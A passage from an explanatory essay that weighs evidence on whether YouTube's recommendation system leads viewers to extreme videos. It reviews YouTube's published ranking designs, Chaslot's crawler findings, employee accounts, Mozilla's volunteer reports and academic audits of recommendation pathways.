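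When one network predicts such different behaviours, changes that improve its prediction of clicks may worsen its prediction of ratings. Kumthekar and colleagues therefore gave the network several sub-networks, which they called experts, and let each prediction draw on them in different proportions. Compared with the standard design, the version with eight experts raised time spent on recommended videos by 0.45% and survey ratings by 3.07%. Some of the improvement came from using a bigger network, since enlarging the standard design gave gains of 0.1% and 1.89%.

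The engineers also corrected for position. People tend to click on whatever is at the top of a list, so a system that learns from clicks may overrate videos that were merely listed first. That error would affect the next round of recommendations, a feedback loop that researchers later studied in simulations. The engineers trained a small side network to estimate how much of a click was due to the video's position and the viewer's device. During training, they added its output to the main network's prediction, which left the main network to account for the rest. They dropped the side network's output when ranking videos for viewers. Engagement rose by 0.24% in their test, compared with 0.01% for the better of two alternatives. They reported no satisfaction figure for this test.

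The next major change replaced the fixed ranking formula with a system that learns how to combine the predictions of viewers' behaviour. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2024) describes this system, which launched first for the videos beside the player, and then on the home page and for Shorts. The system's main reward is "user satisfaction on watches", added up over the long term.

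Wu and colleagues assume that a viewer looks down the list one video at a time and at each one clicks, leaves or moves on. The system puts the videos in order of this score:

score = [p(click) / (p(click) + p(leave))] × lift

The fraction is the chance that a viewer who stops at this video does so by clicking it rather than leaving the list. The lift is the future satisfaction YouTube expects if she clicks, minus what it expects if she leaves. Someone who leaves may go to the home page and find something just as good, in which case a click would have added nothing.

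To check that lift mattered, the engineers ran a version that treated leaving the list as worth nothing. Satisfaction from videos chosen beside the player rose by 0.2%, but satisfaction across YouTube fell by 0.46%, because the list was taking clicks from other pages. Lift is a much better measure than minutes watched because it accounts for what would have happened otherwise. But it counts only what happens on YouTube, so it leaves out the value of anything the viewer would otherwise have done off the site, such as having dinner with friends.

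The system also has secondary objectives, which Wu and colleagues don't name, and it adjusts their weights automatically to keep each one above a set level. One change to the network's design moved a secondary objective by 13.15% without the automatic adjustment and by 1.46% with it. This stability lets engineers keep improving one thing without accidentally damaging another, provided the other is also among their objectives.

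The main objective changed over these years, so anyone who blames watch time has to say which recommender they mean. Readers can't date the changes exactly from the papers, because engineers may publish long after a launch.

### Recommending with a language model

The newest design changes how YouTube finds candidate videos. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, October 2025), which Goodrow co-wrote, describes how they adapted a language model from Google's Gemini family, trained to predict the next word of a text, to predict the next video a person would watch. YouTube already uses the system for both Shorts and longer videos.

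Earlier systems identified each video by an arbitrary number and learned about it from its viewers. PLUM gives each video a Semantic ID, a short series of codes that a separate network computes from the video's content, including its text, images and sound. The first code has 2,048 possible values and narrows down the possible videos the most. The second has 1,024 and describes what the first left out, and each later code adds finer detail. Two videos about baking sourdough might share their first codes and differ in the later ones.

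The codes reflect viewing habits as well as content, because the engineers also trained the network to give similar codes to videos that people often watch together. When they removed this step, the system identified the right next video less often. Because of this training, a speech and an extreme commentary can end up with similar codes if they share an audience, which is relevant to the rabbit-hole thesis. However, co-watching affects the codes only through what the network can detect in the videos themselves.

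The language model then goes through two more rounds of training. In the first, half of the data is people's viewing histories, including how long they watched each video, and the other half is text about videos, such as titles, descriptions and transcripts. In the second, the model learns to generate the codes of the video a viewer clicked on from a description of that viewer. More than 95% of the codes it generates match a real video.

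The engineers calculate a "handcrafted reward" for each click and use it to decide which clicks go into the training data. They say little about how they calculate it, except that it is meant to match viewers' experience. In a related study of model size, they picked the examples using signals of both engagement and satisfaction. So although the model is new, people at YouTube still decide what counts as a good recommendation before training begins.

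The model's general knowledge of language helped less than YouTube's own data. The engineers measured how often the video a person watched next was among the model's ten best guesses. A model with neither kind of earlier training scored 0.19. Starting from the Gemini model raised the score to 0.23, while starting from scratch and training on viewing histories and video text instead raised it to 0.27. Using both gave 0.28.

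The researchers then compared PLUM's recommendations with those of YouTube's best existing candidate generator. For longer videos, 95% of PLUM's impressions were spread over 2.6 times as many different videos as the existing system's, and for Shorts, 13 times as many. People clicked on PLUM's longer videos 1.42 times as often and watched a larger fraction of each one, but spent 0.72 times as long on each view. Multiplying the clicks by the time per view gives about 1.02, so the two systems were almost level on the 2016 measure, watch time per impression. PLUM seems to have recommended shorter videos that people were more likely to finish.

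In live tests, the engineers added PLUM's suggestions to the existing mix and compared the result with giving the best older system the same number of extra places:

| Change with PLUM | Longer videos | Shorts |
|---|---|---|
| Engaged users | +0.07% | +0.28% |
| Click-through rate | +0.76% | +4.96% |
| Views | +0.80% | +0.39% |
| Satisfaction | +0.06% | +0.39% |

He and colleagues give no margins of error and don't define satisfaction, so a gain of 0.06% is hard to interpret. The wider range of videos matters more to this dispute. It means that PLUM can reach more of YouTube's obscure videos, but outsiders can't tell whether that mostly brings people folk music or fringe politics, because they don't break down the videos by subject.

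### Using star ratings to rank videos

Viewer satisfaction went from a side measure in 2016 to the main reward by 2024, so the recommendations now depend heavily on how well YouTube can measure it. Because YouTube predicts most satisfaction ratings from a small number of survey answers, any bias in the answers carries over into the predictions.

Ren, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Alleviate Familiarity Bias in Video Recommendation*, found that people tend to give higher ratings to the kinds of videos they already know. The recommender's predictions therefore favoured familiar channels, so YouTube recommended more of them and viewers saw the same things repeatedly.

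Their remedy divides each predicted rating by the average prediction for videos that are equally familiar to the viewer. Suppose the average is 4.5 stars for channels that Daniel watches constantly and 3.6 for channels that are new to him. A video from one of his favourite channels with a predicted 4.6 stars scores 1.02, and a video from a new channel with a predicted 4.0 scores 1.11. The video from the new channel ranks higher because its predicted rating is further above the average for equally familiar videos.

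YouTube has put this method into its live system. Ren and colleagues report that people spent a larger share of their time on videos new to them, while total watch time held steady. The size of the effect is uncertain because the results in their main table fall outside their own margins of error. Watch time was also among the measures they checked before calling the launch a success. That fits Goodrow's 2026 testimony that YouTube isn't designed to maximize time, but it also shows that the company still monitors watch time closely.

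An outside test suggests that individual viewing times also still have a strong influence. *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (2025) compared chains of 50 recommended Shorts on topics such as the war in Ukraine and the South China Sea dispute, varying how long the simulated viewer watched. Differences of 3 to 60 seconds caused large and lasting changes in what YouTube recommended next. The researchers didn't control every other source of variation, and they measured whether the videos stayed on topic, not whether they became more extreme.

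Even when corrected for familiarity, ratings come only from people who chose a video and watched it, so they leave out everyone whom the title put off. A follower of an extremist channel may also be as satisfied as Goodrow's flat-earth viewer, in which case a recommender that maximizes satisfaction will offer the channel to people like that follower.

### What the engineers don't publish

The largest gap in what YouTube has published is the final weights. Its engineers have explained which kinds of behaviour their systems predict and how the systems combine the predictions, but not how much a predicted minute counts relative to a predicted star. They also haven't published the reward formulas for the reinforcement-learning system or PLUM. In the invented example above, changing one weight reversed the order of two videos, so an outsider who knows the rest of the design still can't work out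 what YouTube would recommend.

The engineers counted clicks, minutes watched, views and ratings, and sometimes the variety of videos, but none of them measured how extreme the recommended videos were or reported separate results for politics, health or news. Their papers also don't cover YouTube's later decision to recommend borderline videos less often, a policy the company added on top of these predictions. The research therefore doesn't show whether any of the changes made Holocaust-denial videos more or less common on people's home pages.

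The live tests were also too short to detect changes in beliefs, and the engineers didn't try to measure them. Wu and colleagues ran theirs for weeks, and Chen and colleagues ran theirs for several days. Each test compared two versions of the recommender, with no comparison group that got no recommendations, so the results can't show how much of people's viewing the recommender causes.

Finally, almost all the published results are averages over very large numbers of people. Suppose a change led one viewer in 10,000, or 200,000 people on a service with two billion daily users, to watch twice as much as before, all of it extreme, and had no effect on anyone else. If those viewers started out watching an average amount, total watch time would rise by about 0.01%. The smallest gain in viewing time that Chen and colleagues reported was seven times as large, at 0.07%, and came from adding some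 exploratory recommendations to the training data.

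## What former employees and viewers reported

Some former employees and viewers say they saw the recommender draw people into extreme material, an effect that might not show up in the engineers' averages. Journalists have relied most on Guillaume Chaslot, a French engineer who worked on the recommender and later wrote a program to test it.

### Chaslot's time at Google

Accounts differ on when Chaslot worked on the recommender. VICE News' *How YouTube's algorithm prioritizes conspiracy theories* (2018) gives the year as 2010, while MIT Technology Review (2018) places him at YouTube in 2011 and then at Google until 2013. He told VICE News that YouTube was programming the recommender to maximize watch time while he was there, but YouTube didn't switch its suggestions to watch time until March 2012. He may have seen engineers preparing the change, since Goodrow's team began work on it in 2011.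 He can't have seen the 2016 deep-learning system from inside the company. YouTube told Technology Review that its recommender had "changed substantially" since he was an employee.

Chaslot says he tried to get people out of their filter bubbles, the narrow range of material that software keeps offering them because it resembles what they chose earlier. In 2011 he built a prototype that used a person's Google search history. Someone who searched for "Ford Focus" would first see results about that car, then about cars in general, and further down about things they had looked up before, such as ice skating. He told KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, that his manager advised him against this kind of work, that he carried on anyway, and that Google fired him shortly afterwards. In the Columbia Journalism Review's *The YouTube 'radicalization engine' debate continues* (2020), he says that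 YouTube put "very little effort" into quality and rejected all his proposals for recommending better videos.

The prototype was meant to make recommendations less narrow, which would not necessarily make them less extreme. Some of its variety came from the viewer's own earlier searches, so someone who had once looked up flat-earth theories might have seen them again further down the page.

Google hasn't given a public account of his departure. When Technology Review asked Google and YouTube about his claim that Google fired him for trying to give users more control, neither addressed it. The Guardian reported in 2018 that the ostensible reason was poor performance. *The many faces fighting disinformation*, a profile by the European group EU DisinfoLab, says only that he left after failing to convince his colleagues. Even if Google did fire him over the proposals, that wouldn't show whether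 he was right about the recommender, which he set out to test from outside.

### The program and the 2016 election

Chaslot's program searches YouTube for a phrase, opens one of the results, and records the video in Up Next. It then opens that video, records the next suggestion, and continues for several steps. The program has no viewing history, so one person's tastes don't affect the suggestions. After thousands of repetitions, it counts how often each video has come up. This count measures how many paths lead to a video but not how many people follow them.

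Between August and November 2016 he collected about 8,000 videos this way, half from searches for "Trump" and half from searches for "Clinton". The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology companies, reports that he found more than 80% of the recommended videos favoured Trump, whichever name he had searched for.

Paul Lewis and Erin McCormick examined his data for the Guardian in *How an ex-YouTube insider investigated its secret algorithm* (2018). They looked at the 1,000 videos the program had encountered most often. Just over a third were neutral or unrelated to the election. Of the other 643, 551 favoured Trump and 92 favoured Clinton, a ratio of six to one. The Guardian also found dozens of clips with wild claims about Clinton, including that she had syphilis and had suffered a mental breakdown.

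YouTube said it strongly disagreed with the Guardian's method and conclusions, and that its recommendations reflected what people searched for, which videos existed and what viewers chose to watch. Chaslot told the Columbia Journalism Review that Google had also promised to publish a blog post refuting him but never did.

YouTube's explanation may be partly right. If six times as many popular election videos favoured Trump as Clinton, a recommender with no political leaning could produce the same ratio, and the Guardian's count doesn't include the videos YouTube could have recommended instead. But the explanation doesn't contradict the claim that YouTube recommends extreme videos to people who did not seek them. Someone who searches for Clinton and is offered a story linking her to satanic cults hasn't asked for it, even if many other people have.

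The six-to-one ratio also reflects only which candidate each video favored. A Trump campaign speech and the satanism story each count once for Trump, so the ratio can't show whether the videos became more extreme from one layer to the next.

The program's lack of a viewing history probably matters less here than it would on the home page, because Up Next depends mainly on the current video. A bigger limitation is that the program always takes the next suggestion, while real viewers may ignore it, search for something else or stop watching.

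Several well-known reports share Chaslot as a source. Tufekci cited his work as her main confirmation. Fortune supported her by citing a Wall Street Journal investigation, which had help from a former YouTube engineer, apparently Chaslot. The agreement among Tufekci, the Journal and the Guardian is therefore weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

### AlgoTransparency and YouTube's replies

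In 2017 Chaslot founded AlgoTransparency, which publishes results from this kind of tracking. Responsible Intelligent Systems (2017), a research group at Utrecht University, reported some of his early figures. After a search about climate change, 70% of the videos YouTube then recommended called climate change a hoax, compared with 25% of the first 20 results on Google. When he asked whether the Earth was flat or round, 90% of the recommended videos promoted flat-earth theory.

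The Google comparison gives some idea of what another system would offer for the same question, but it is rough because Google was mostly searching written pages. The flat-earth figure is harder to interpret. Few people make videos arguing that the Earth is round, so even a recommender that picked at random from videos on the subject might offer mostly flat-earth ones.

AlgoTransparency later switched to monitoring several hundred information channels and counting how many led to the same recommended video. In 2019 it reported that, among videos analysing the Mueller report on Russian interference in the 2016 election, the one recommended from the most channels came from RT, a Russian state broadcaster. The Next Web's *'YouTube recommendations are toxic,' says dev who worked on the algorithm* (2019) adds that other videos about the report received more recommendations in total. RT's was unusual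 because so many channels led to it for two days despite its few views.

Google told The Next Web that it had "been unable to reproduce the results here", as with most of AlgoTransparency's assertions, and that the tool didn't reflect how recommendations work. Chaslot answered that Google could settle the question by publishing which videos it recommends, but Google didn't do so. Google has records of what it recommended, so outsiders can learn little from its failure to reproduce a result unless it explains what it tried. Chaslot also said that a Google engineer, in a talk on correcting bias in YouTube, had used as an example a video that AlgoTransparency had already flagged.

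A developer who checked AlgoTransparency himself also had doubts. According to TechSparx's *YouTube video recommendation algorithm reportedly preferences conspiracy videos* (2018), he entered one of the site's search phrases in two browsers and got matching results that differed from the site's. He didn't claim to have proved the site wrong, and one person's check is weak evidence, especially as YouTube's suggestions change over time.

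In February 2018 Chaslot wrote on Twitter that the algorithm he had worked on had recommended Alex Jones's videos more than 15 billion times. Jones is the American broadcaster who claimed that the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting was a hoax. Two months later Chaslot told Technology Review that outsiders had no way of knowing how often YouTube recommends a video. He said a clip with 2.5 million views might have got them from 50 million recommendations, or from 500,000 and a lot of sharing. The 15 billion figure must therefore be an estimate, and it probably includes years after he left the company.

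### Chaslot's view of YouTube's changes

When YouTube said in early 2019 that it would stop recommending some conspiracy videos, including flat-earth ones, Chaslot called the decision "a historic victory", as HuffPost's *Man Praises YouTube's Crackdown On Conspiracy Videos He Once Promoted* (2019) reported. He also predicted that it would save thousands of people, according to Tubefilter (2019). But by June he was telling The Next Web that the recommendations were "toxic" and that the best short-term solution was to remove them.

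According to EU DisinfoLab's later profile of Chaslot, YouTube changed its algorithm 30 times to deal with the problems he had raised about terrorist videos but took no action on flat-earth ones. That is hard to reconcile with what he had celebrated in 2019, unless the profile means only the 2017 changes. He also helped to measure the effect of YouTube's new policy. For *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos* (2020), Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid trained software to recognise conspiracy videos and tracked recommendations from more than 1,000 channels for a year.

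He has continued to argue that watch time is the wrong objective. In an interview with Gradient Flow, a data-science publication, he argued that extreme videos would do less well if YouTube optimized for viewers' answers to questions such as whether they had enjoyed a video or found it helpful. He said YouTube didn't even try such alternatives. But YouTube told Technology Review in 2018 that it was already using surveys and likes to measure satisfaction.

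There is also evidence against his prediction. The Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* cites a Reuters report on YouTube's 2017 decision to favour videos that people would find more gratifying. YouTube's executives acknowledged at the time that the change could help misinformation and hoaxes spread.

Chaslot has also offered an explanation that doesn't depend on watch time. In a late-2019 talk summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, he said flat-earthers and anti-vaccine campaigners do well partly because they are very active and put a lot of effort into their videos. If so, they would also do well under many other recommendation objectives.

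### Warnings from other employees

Mark Bergen of Bloomberg reported that many people besides Chaslot were worried. For his April 2019 report, *YouTube Executives Ignored Warnings, Letting Toxic Videos Run Rampant*, he interviewed more than 20 current and former employees, according to The Week's *YouTube ignored warnings about toxic content as it pursued higher engagement*. They told him that scores of people at YouTube and Google had raised concerns about false and inflammatory videos. The usual response was "Don't rock the boat."

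Bergen reports that one employee wanted to stop recommending videos that fell just short of breaking the hate-speech rules, and another wanted to track such videos in a spreadsheet. In February 2018 a video that called survivors of the Parkland school shooting "crisis actors" reached YouTube's trending page. Policy staff then suggested limiting recommendations on that page to vetted news sources, but management refused. Engadget's *YouTube execs reportedly shrugged off warnings about toxic videos* (2019) reports Bergen's explanation that executives cared more about keeping viewers engaged. By then YouTube had spent four years pursuing its billion-hour goal.

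Employees are good witnesses to what their managers wanted because they made the proposals, heard the answers and knew what the company rewarded. More than 20 of them are unlikely to have imagined the same resistance. YouTube's own papers also confirm that it ranked videos mainly by expected watch time in 2016. The employees' accounts may still be one-sided, because people whose proposals succeeded had less reason to speak to a reporter.

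Employees' accounts are much weaker evidence of what happened to the audience. One employee grouped alt-right videos into an imaginary category to compare their popularity with YouTube's real categories. Bergen reports that the category ranked with music, sport and video games by engagement. But engagement doesn't show how people found the videos, because viewing by followers who search for a channel counts the same as viewing by people who reach it through autoplay. To find out whether the recommender had created the demand, the employee would have needed to know what the same people would have watched without it.

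YouTube disputed Bergen's account of its priorities. Its spokesperson replied that "generally extreme content does not perform well on the platform". Gizmodo expressed surprise at this reply in *YouTube Says 'Extreme' Videos Don't Do Well*.

### Mohan's denial

Neal Mohan had made the same argument a few days earlier, in a March 2019 interview with the New York Times. He said that extreme videos don't have a disproportionate effect on watch time, and that their watch time often earns nothing because advertisers avoid them. TheWrap reported that he called it "purely a myth" that YouTube deliberately promotes such videos.

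Advertising gives YouTube's executives a reason to dislike extreme videos. That doesn't show what the recommender did, because the ranking score in the 2016 system estimated watch time and had no term for advertising revenue. Most serious critics, including Tufekci, don't say that YouTube promoted extremism on purpose.

Mohan also said that a video's extremeness "is not a signal that feeds into the recommendations". But a network trained on the order in which people watch videos can learn a path towards fringe politics without that signal.

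Mohan gave no figures for his claim about watch time, which would weaken the rabbit-hole thesis if it were true of the viewers the thesis is about. Mark Zuckerberg had acknowledged in 2018 that borderline posts were more engaging on Facebook, and The Next Web asked Google whether the same was true of YouTube. Google declined to answer, although its spokesperson said at a conference that company studies showed people engaging more with quality videos. Both companies could be right, since their services differ. Mohan's claim could also be true on average but false for a small minority of viewers.

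### Caleb Cain's viewing history

Kevin Roose, who had interviewed Mohan, told the best-known individual story in the New York Times in June 2019. *The Making of a YouTube Radical* is about Caleb Cain, a 26-year-old American who had become absorbed in far-right videos. Cain told PBS that when this began he was depressed, had dropped out of college and was living at home again. He gave Roose his entire YouTube history, more than 12,000 videos and more than 2,500 searches, so Roose didn't have to rely on Cain's memory alone. The history shows a path from self-help videos to Stefan Molyneux, a far-right commentator who also gave self-help advice, and on to more extreme channels.

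Cain's viewing history is much better evidence than Tufekci's recollection of what YouTube offered her. It gives the order in which he watched videos that he says changed his politics. But it leaves out the videos YouTube showed him that he didn't click. Without them, nobody can tell whether YouTube heavily promoted Molyneux's videos to him or he chose them over videos on other subjects.

In *Susan Wojcicki Wants You To Think That YouTube's Algorithm is All-Powerful*, the political scientist Kevin Munger doubts that any realistic way of recommending videos would have kept Cain from ever seeing Molyneux, because Molyneux was popular. He also asks how different Cain's experience would have been if YouTube had worked like cable news, which runs one programme after another. That comparison is a good test of the claim that people watch more extreme material than they would by their own choice.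 But even if YouTube's recommendations made little difference to whether Cain found Molyneux, they could have greatly affected how many hours he spent watching him.

The same history also shows how Cain left the far right. By 2018 YouTube was recommending left-wing video makers who imitated the style of the far-right ones and argued with them. Watching these videos helped change his mind, so the recommendations helped undo any radicalizing they had done. The software was probably responding to an interest in political argument, and some of the people who shared that interest had moved left.

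Mark Ledwich, a software engineer whose audit found that YouTube favoured mainstream channels, called the story part of a "myth". He and Roose debated it on the Big Technology Podcast episode *Does YouTube Radicalize?* A single case like Cain's can show that radicalization through YouTube is possible, but not how often it happens.

Tubefilter (2018) describes interviews at a flat-earth convention, where many attendees said that videos YouTube recommended had helped to convince them. One said that the videos "came on autoplay", months after he had been watching Alex Jones. Interviewing more people who were already convinced wouldn't show how many others were recommended the same videos and dismissed them. The interviews do give some support to the claim that YouTube recommended extreme videos to people who weren't looking for them, although the attendee who mentioned autoplay had already been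 watching conspiracy videos.

### The New York Times in Brazil

In August 2019 Max Fisher and Amanda Taub argued in *How YouTube Radicalized Brazil*, also in the New York Times, that the recommender had helped the far right to grow in the years before Jair Bolsonaro won the presidency in 2018. They interviewed activists, teachers and young people who described finding right-wing politics through YouTube, and doctors whose patients had picked up false beliefs about the Zika virus there. They also drew on work by Harvard researchers, who had followed recommendations from Brazilian videos and found that they often led to right-wing channels and conspiracy theories, even when the starting video was entertainment.

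The New York Times reporters said on Reddit that it was fairly easy to study the recommender from outside because its inputs and outputs are public. This is only partly true, because anyone can collect the recommendations beside a video, but only YouTube can see each viewer's history and which recommendations that viewer followed. The reporters also said that they had spent a lot of time deciding how to define extremism, because they didn't want the story to be about views that merely struck them as extreme.

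YouTube challenged the researchers' methods and said its internal data contradicted their findings. According to CJR, YouTube then refused to give the newspaper that data or other statistics that would have shown who was right.

The data show that YouTube's recommendations could lead viewers to far-right channels, and the interviews show that some people's politics changed while they watched. Neither shows how many Brazilians followed those recommendations, or how many would have moved right anyway after years of recession and corruption scandals. Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher whom CJR cites, argues that YouTube could remove its recommender entirely and remain one of the largest sources of far-right propaganda online, because much of its appeal comes from its celebrity culture and communities.

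### Mozilla's volunteers

Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, had complained that YouTube attacked its critics' methods but published no data that outsiders could check. It then collected data from viewers through a browser extension, RegretsReporter, which let volunteers report any YouTube video they regretted watching. Mozilla published the results as *YouTube Regrets* in 2021. It had supported Chaslot's work with a fellowship, so it was not a neutral party.

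About 37,000 people installed Mozilla's RegretsReporter browser extension. Between July 2020 and May 2021, 1,662 of them, in 91 countries, sent in 3,362 reports of videos they regretted watching. YouTube had recommended 71% of the reported videos. If recommendations drive about 70% of viewing, as YouTube's Neal Mohan said in 2018, that is almost exactly the share one would expect if recommendations were no more likely than other routes to lead people to videos they regretted. News coverage often treated the figure as proof that the recommender was to blame.

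Mozilla's comparison with search is more informative. Volunteers were 40% more likely to regret a video that YouTube had recommended than one they had searched for. Part of that gap would exist with any recommender, though, because people who search already know roughly what they want.

The volunteers weren't typical viewers either, since they had chosen to install a tool for complaining about YouTube. Fewer than one in twenty of them ever used it to send a report. People who enjoyed extreme videos had no reason to report them, so the study probably missed the viewers who matter most to the rabbit-hole thesis. Mozilla also let volunteers decide what counted as a regret, which could be anything from a violent clip to a video that wasted ten minutes. It later used the extension for a controlled test of whether YouTube's "dislike" and "not interested" buttons work.

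In 43.6% of the reports for which Mozilla knew what the volunteer had watched beforehand, the regretted recommendation was unrelated to those videos. This supports the claim that YouTube recommends unwelcome videos to people who did not seek them, but the pattern looks more like scattered suggestions than a steady descent into a rabbit hole.

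## Audits by crawlers and simulated accounts

Mozilla's volunteers could report only the recommendations they noticed and disliked. Researchers who wanted a fuller record wrote programs to collect recommendations automatically, as Chaslot had done in 2016. Some of these programs have no viewing history. Others first watch many videos from one side of politics so that YouTube personalizes their recommendations. Both kinds provide evidence mainly about the first two claims of the rabbit-hole thesis, that YouTube recommends extreme videos to people who did not seek them and that its recommendations steadily become more extreme.

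### Commenters who moved towards the alt-right

One of the earliest large audits also tracked real people. Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, collected 330,925 videos from 349 channels, along with the 72 million comments that viewers had left on them. They sorted the channels into four groups:

- The Intellectual Dark Web (85 channels) is a loose set of academics and podcast hosts, such as Jordan Peterson and Joe Rogan, who discuss contentious subjects like race and IQ without necessarily taking extreme positions.
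- The alt-lite (112 channels) consists of right-wing activists who deny being white supremacists but often flirt with white supremacist ideas.
- The alt-right (84 channels) supports ideas such as a state for white people only. These were the extreme channels in this study.
- Media channels (68) served as a comparison.

Two of the researchers labelled most of the channels after watching at least five minutes of each. They agreed about 76% of the time before discussing the channels they had labelled differently, and they used the alt-right label only for the most extreme channels.

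YouTube doesn't publish who watches a video, but anyone can see who comments on it. Horta Ribeiro and his colleagues therefore treated a comment as a sign of viewing. They identified people who had commented only on the milder channels in a given period and checked whether they later commented on alt-right videos.

In 2017, about 1.25 million people commented only on Intellectual Dark Web or alt-lite videos. More than 60,000 of them later commented on alt-right videos, most on just one or two. That is about 5% of the original group. The researchers report roughly 12% because they count only the people they could still track afterwards. People who had commented only on media channels were less than half as likely to go on to comment on an alt-right video.

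The researchers also traced the earlier comments of people who commented on alt-right videos in 2018. Roughly 40% had started out commenting only on the milder channels, and at most 6% had started out on the media channels. The 40% is compatible with the 5% because the alt-right's audience was small enough that a small share of the milder channels' large audience could make up much of it. The 40% is more useful for studying how the alt-right recruits, while the 5% is more useful to a parent whose son has started watching Joe Rogan.

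The media channels were an imperfect comparison because they included GQ, Glamour and Cosmopolitan as well as news outlets. People who comment on fashion videos may care less about politics, which could account for part of the gap.

In *Algorithmic Extremism* (2019), Ledwich and Zaitsev objected that very few viewers comment. Peterson's most popular video, for example, had 4.7 million views and about 10,000 comments. They added that people also comment to provoke. Horta Ribeiro's team had checked 900 random comments and found only five that criticized the video, which is a good answer to the second objection. It doesn't answer the first, because commenters may be the most enthusiastic viewers and so the most likely to move on to more extreme videos.

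These people did go on to comment on more extreme videos, as the thesis predicts. But a comment doesn't show how someone reached a video. The commenters may have followed recommendations, searched, or heard of a channel from another host. Rogan interviewed the alt-lite YouTuber Carl Benjamin, and Benjamin debated the white supremacist Richard Spencer, so a Rogan fan could have reached Spencer by searching for their names. The comments therefore can't show that people watched more extreme material than they would have chosen without the recommender. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that their work gives little insight into the causes.

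### A random walk through the recommendations

To examine the recommender itself, the same researchers collected about 2.5 million video recommendations and 14,000 channel recommendations between May and July 2019. Video recommendations appear beside a playing video. Channel recommendations were related channels listed on a channel's page, so viewers saw them only if they opened that page.

From each set the researchers built a map that linked one channel to another whenever YouTube recommended the second from the first, with stronger links for more frequent recommendations. A simulated walker then started at one of the channels, usually a popular one, and followed five links at random, with stronger links more likely. The researchers repeated this 10,000 times for each starting group and counted how many walks reached a channel from another group.

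| Walk of five steps | Channel recommendations | Video recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| From the Intellectual Dark Web to the alt-lite | 25% | 7% |
| From the alt-lite to the alt-right | 4% | 0.05% |
| From media channels to the Intellectual Dark Web | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| From media channels to the alt-lite | just under 1% | 1.5% |

About one walk in 25 from the alt-lite reached an alt-right channel through channel pages, compared with about one in 2,000 through the suggestions beside videos, which people see far more often.

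Even the video figures overstate what a viewer would encounter. More than three-quarters of the recommended videos came from channels outside the 349, and the researchers had the walker ignore them because otherwise nearly every walk would have left the map. If one recommendation in five stays on the map, a five-step walk will stay on it only about once in 3,000 tries. Horta Ribeiro and his colleagues call the video walks less realistic and give more weight to the channel walks, which ended when the walker left the map.

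The walks support the first claim for the alt-lite, which YouTube did suggest to viewers of milder channels. They give almost no support to the idea that the suggestions beside videos led viewers on to the alt-right. The researchers note that a tiny percentage of an enormous number of views could still be a lot of people, and that YouTube may have promoted alt-right videos more in the past. By May 2019 YouTube had announced that it would recommend borderline videos less often, so these walks don't test the recommender that Tufekci used in 2016 or the one that suggested videos to Caleb Cain.

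### Traffic between political groups

Ledwich and Zaitsev drew the opposite conclusion from similar data. They chose 816 channels that devoted more than 30% of their videos to American politics or culture and, in most cases, had more than 10,000 subscribers. They and a volunteer watched the channels and gave each up to four of 18 labels, such as "Partisan Left", "Conspiracy" and "White Identitarian" (for channels that promote white superiority). The researchers kept a label if at least two of the three people chose it, then combined the labels into 13 groups.

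Every day a crawler with no account and no history recorded which videos YouTube suggested beside each video. Only YouTube knows how often viewers actually see a suggestion, so Ledwich and Zaitsev estimated it:

impressions from A to B = (share of A's recommendations that lead to B) × (A's views) × 10

The 10 stands for the top ten suggestions beside each video. If a video has 1,000 views and a quarter of its suggestions lead to channel B, the formula gives B 2,500 impressions. The researchers could add these up to compare how many recommendations one group sent to another with how many it got back.

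Recommendations favored mainstream and partisan news channels over most other groups. Viewers of conspiracy channels received an estimated 5.5 million more recommendations for Partisan Right channels than Partisan Right viewers received for conspiracy channels. The 37 White Identitarian channels received almost no recommendations from other groups. Fox News got over half of all recommendations for Partisan Right channels. Independent channels were at a disadvantage on both the right and the left, including socialist ones. The researchers found partial support for only one of the four popular beliefs they tested, that YouTube keeps viewers among channels similar to those they already watch.

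From this they concluded that YouTube "actively discourages" people from visiting extremist channels. The data don't establish this, because a recommender that simply favoured popular channels would produce the same flow towards Fox News and CNN without discouraging anything. The net figures also hide any smaller flow in the opposite direction. If 100 recommendations go from conspiracy channels to Fox News and 10 go back, Fox News has a net gain of 90, but 10 of its viewers have seen a suggestion for a conspiracy channel.

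Ledwich and Zaitsev's channel groups also differ from Horta Ribeiro's in ways that affect the result. They give Stefan Molyneux, whose videos featured heavily in Cain's viewing history, as an example of a White Identitarian, while Horta Ribeiro and his colleagues put him in the alt-lite. A viewer who goes from Rogan to Molyneux has therefore reached the far end of Ledwich and Zaitsev's scale but only the middle of Horta Ribeiro's.

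### The objection to logged-out audits

Critics of *Algorithmic Extremism* focused on its crawler's lack of a viewing history. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who had spent a year studying radicalization on YouTube with his students, wrote that the study "didn't analyze real users" and had no model of how users behave, according to Tubefilter. Quartz's *It's hard to know if YouTube's algorithm promotes radicalization* reported his argument that the study's design rested on a flawed premise.

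Ledwich and Zaitsev had anticipated this objection. They thought it would be odd for YouTube to use vastly different criteria for anonymous and signed-in viewers, given how hard it is to build even one recommender. McCann, in *A critique of “Algorithmic Extremism”*, replied that the whole purpose of a recommender is to fit its suggestions to the individual, and that YouTube's own engineers describe how they use people's viewing histories. He rewrote the study's abstract to confine its conclusions to people who are new to YouTube. Ledwich and Zaitsev had named anonymity as their study's main limitation and noticed that recommendations become more specific with each video watched.

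McCann's narrower version is the better reading. As with Chaslot's program, the missing watch history matters less for Up Next than it would for the home page. The crawl is therefore reasonable evidence that in 2019, someone new to YouTube who opened a mainstream news video was unlikely to see a white nationalist channel beside it.

The crawl can't settle the claim about how one person's recommendations change as that person keeps watching, because the crawler watched no videos and looked only one step ahead from each one. Ledwich and Zaitsev also went beyond their data when they combined their results with the 70% figure for recommended viewing and concluded that most views on YouTube go to left-leaning mainstream videos. That would follow only if signed-in viewers received the same recommendations as anonymous ones.

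The objection that Ledwich and Zaitsev weren't signed in applies equally to findings that support the rabbit-hole thesis. Tubefilter also raised it against Horta Ribeiro's random walks, whose researchers hadn't signed in. A critic who dismisses Ledwich and Zaitsev for this reason can't rely on the 4% of those walks that reached the alt-right.

### French news without a history

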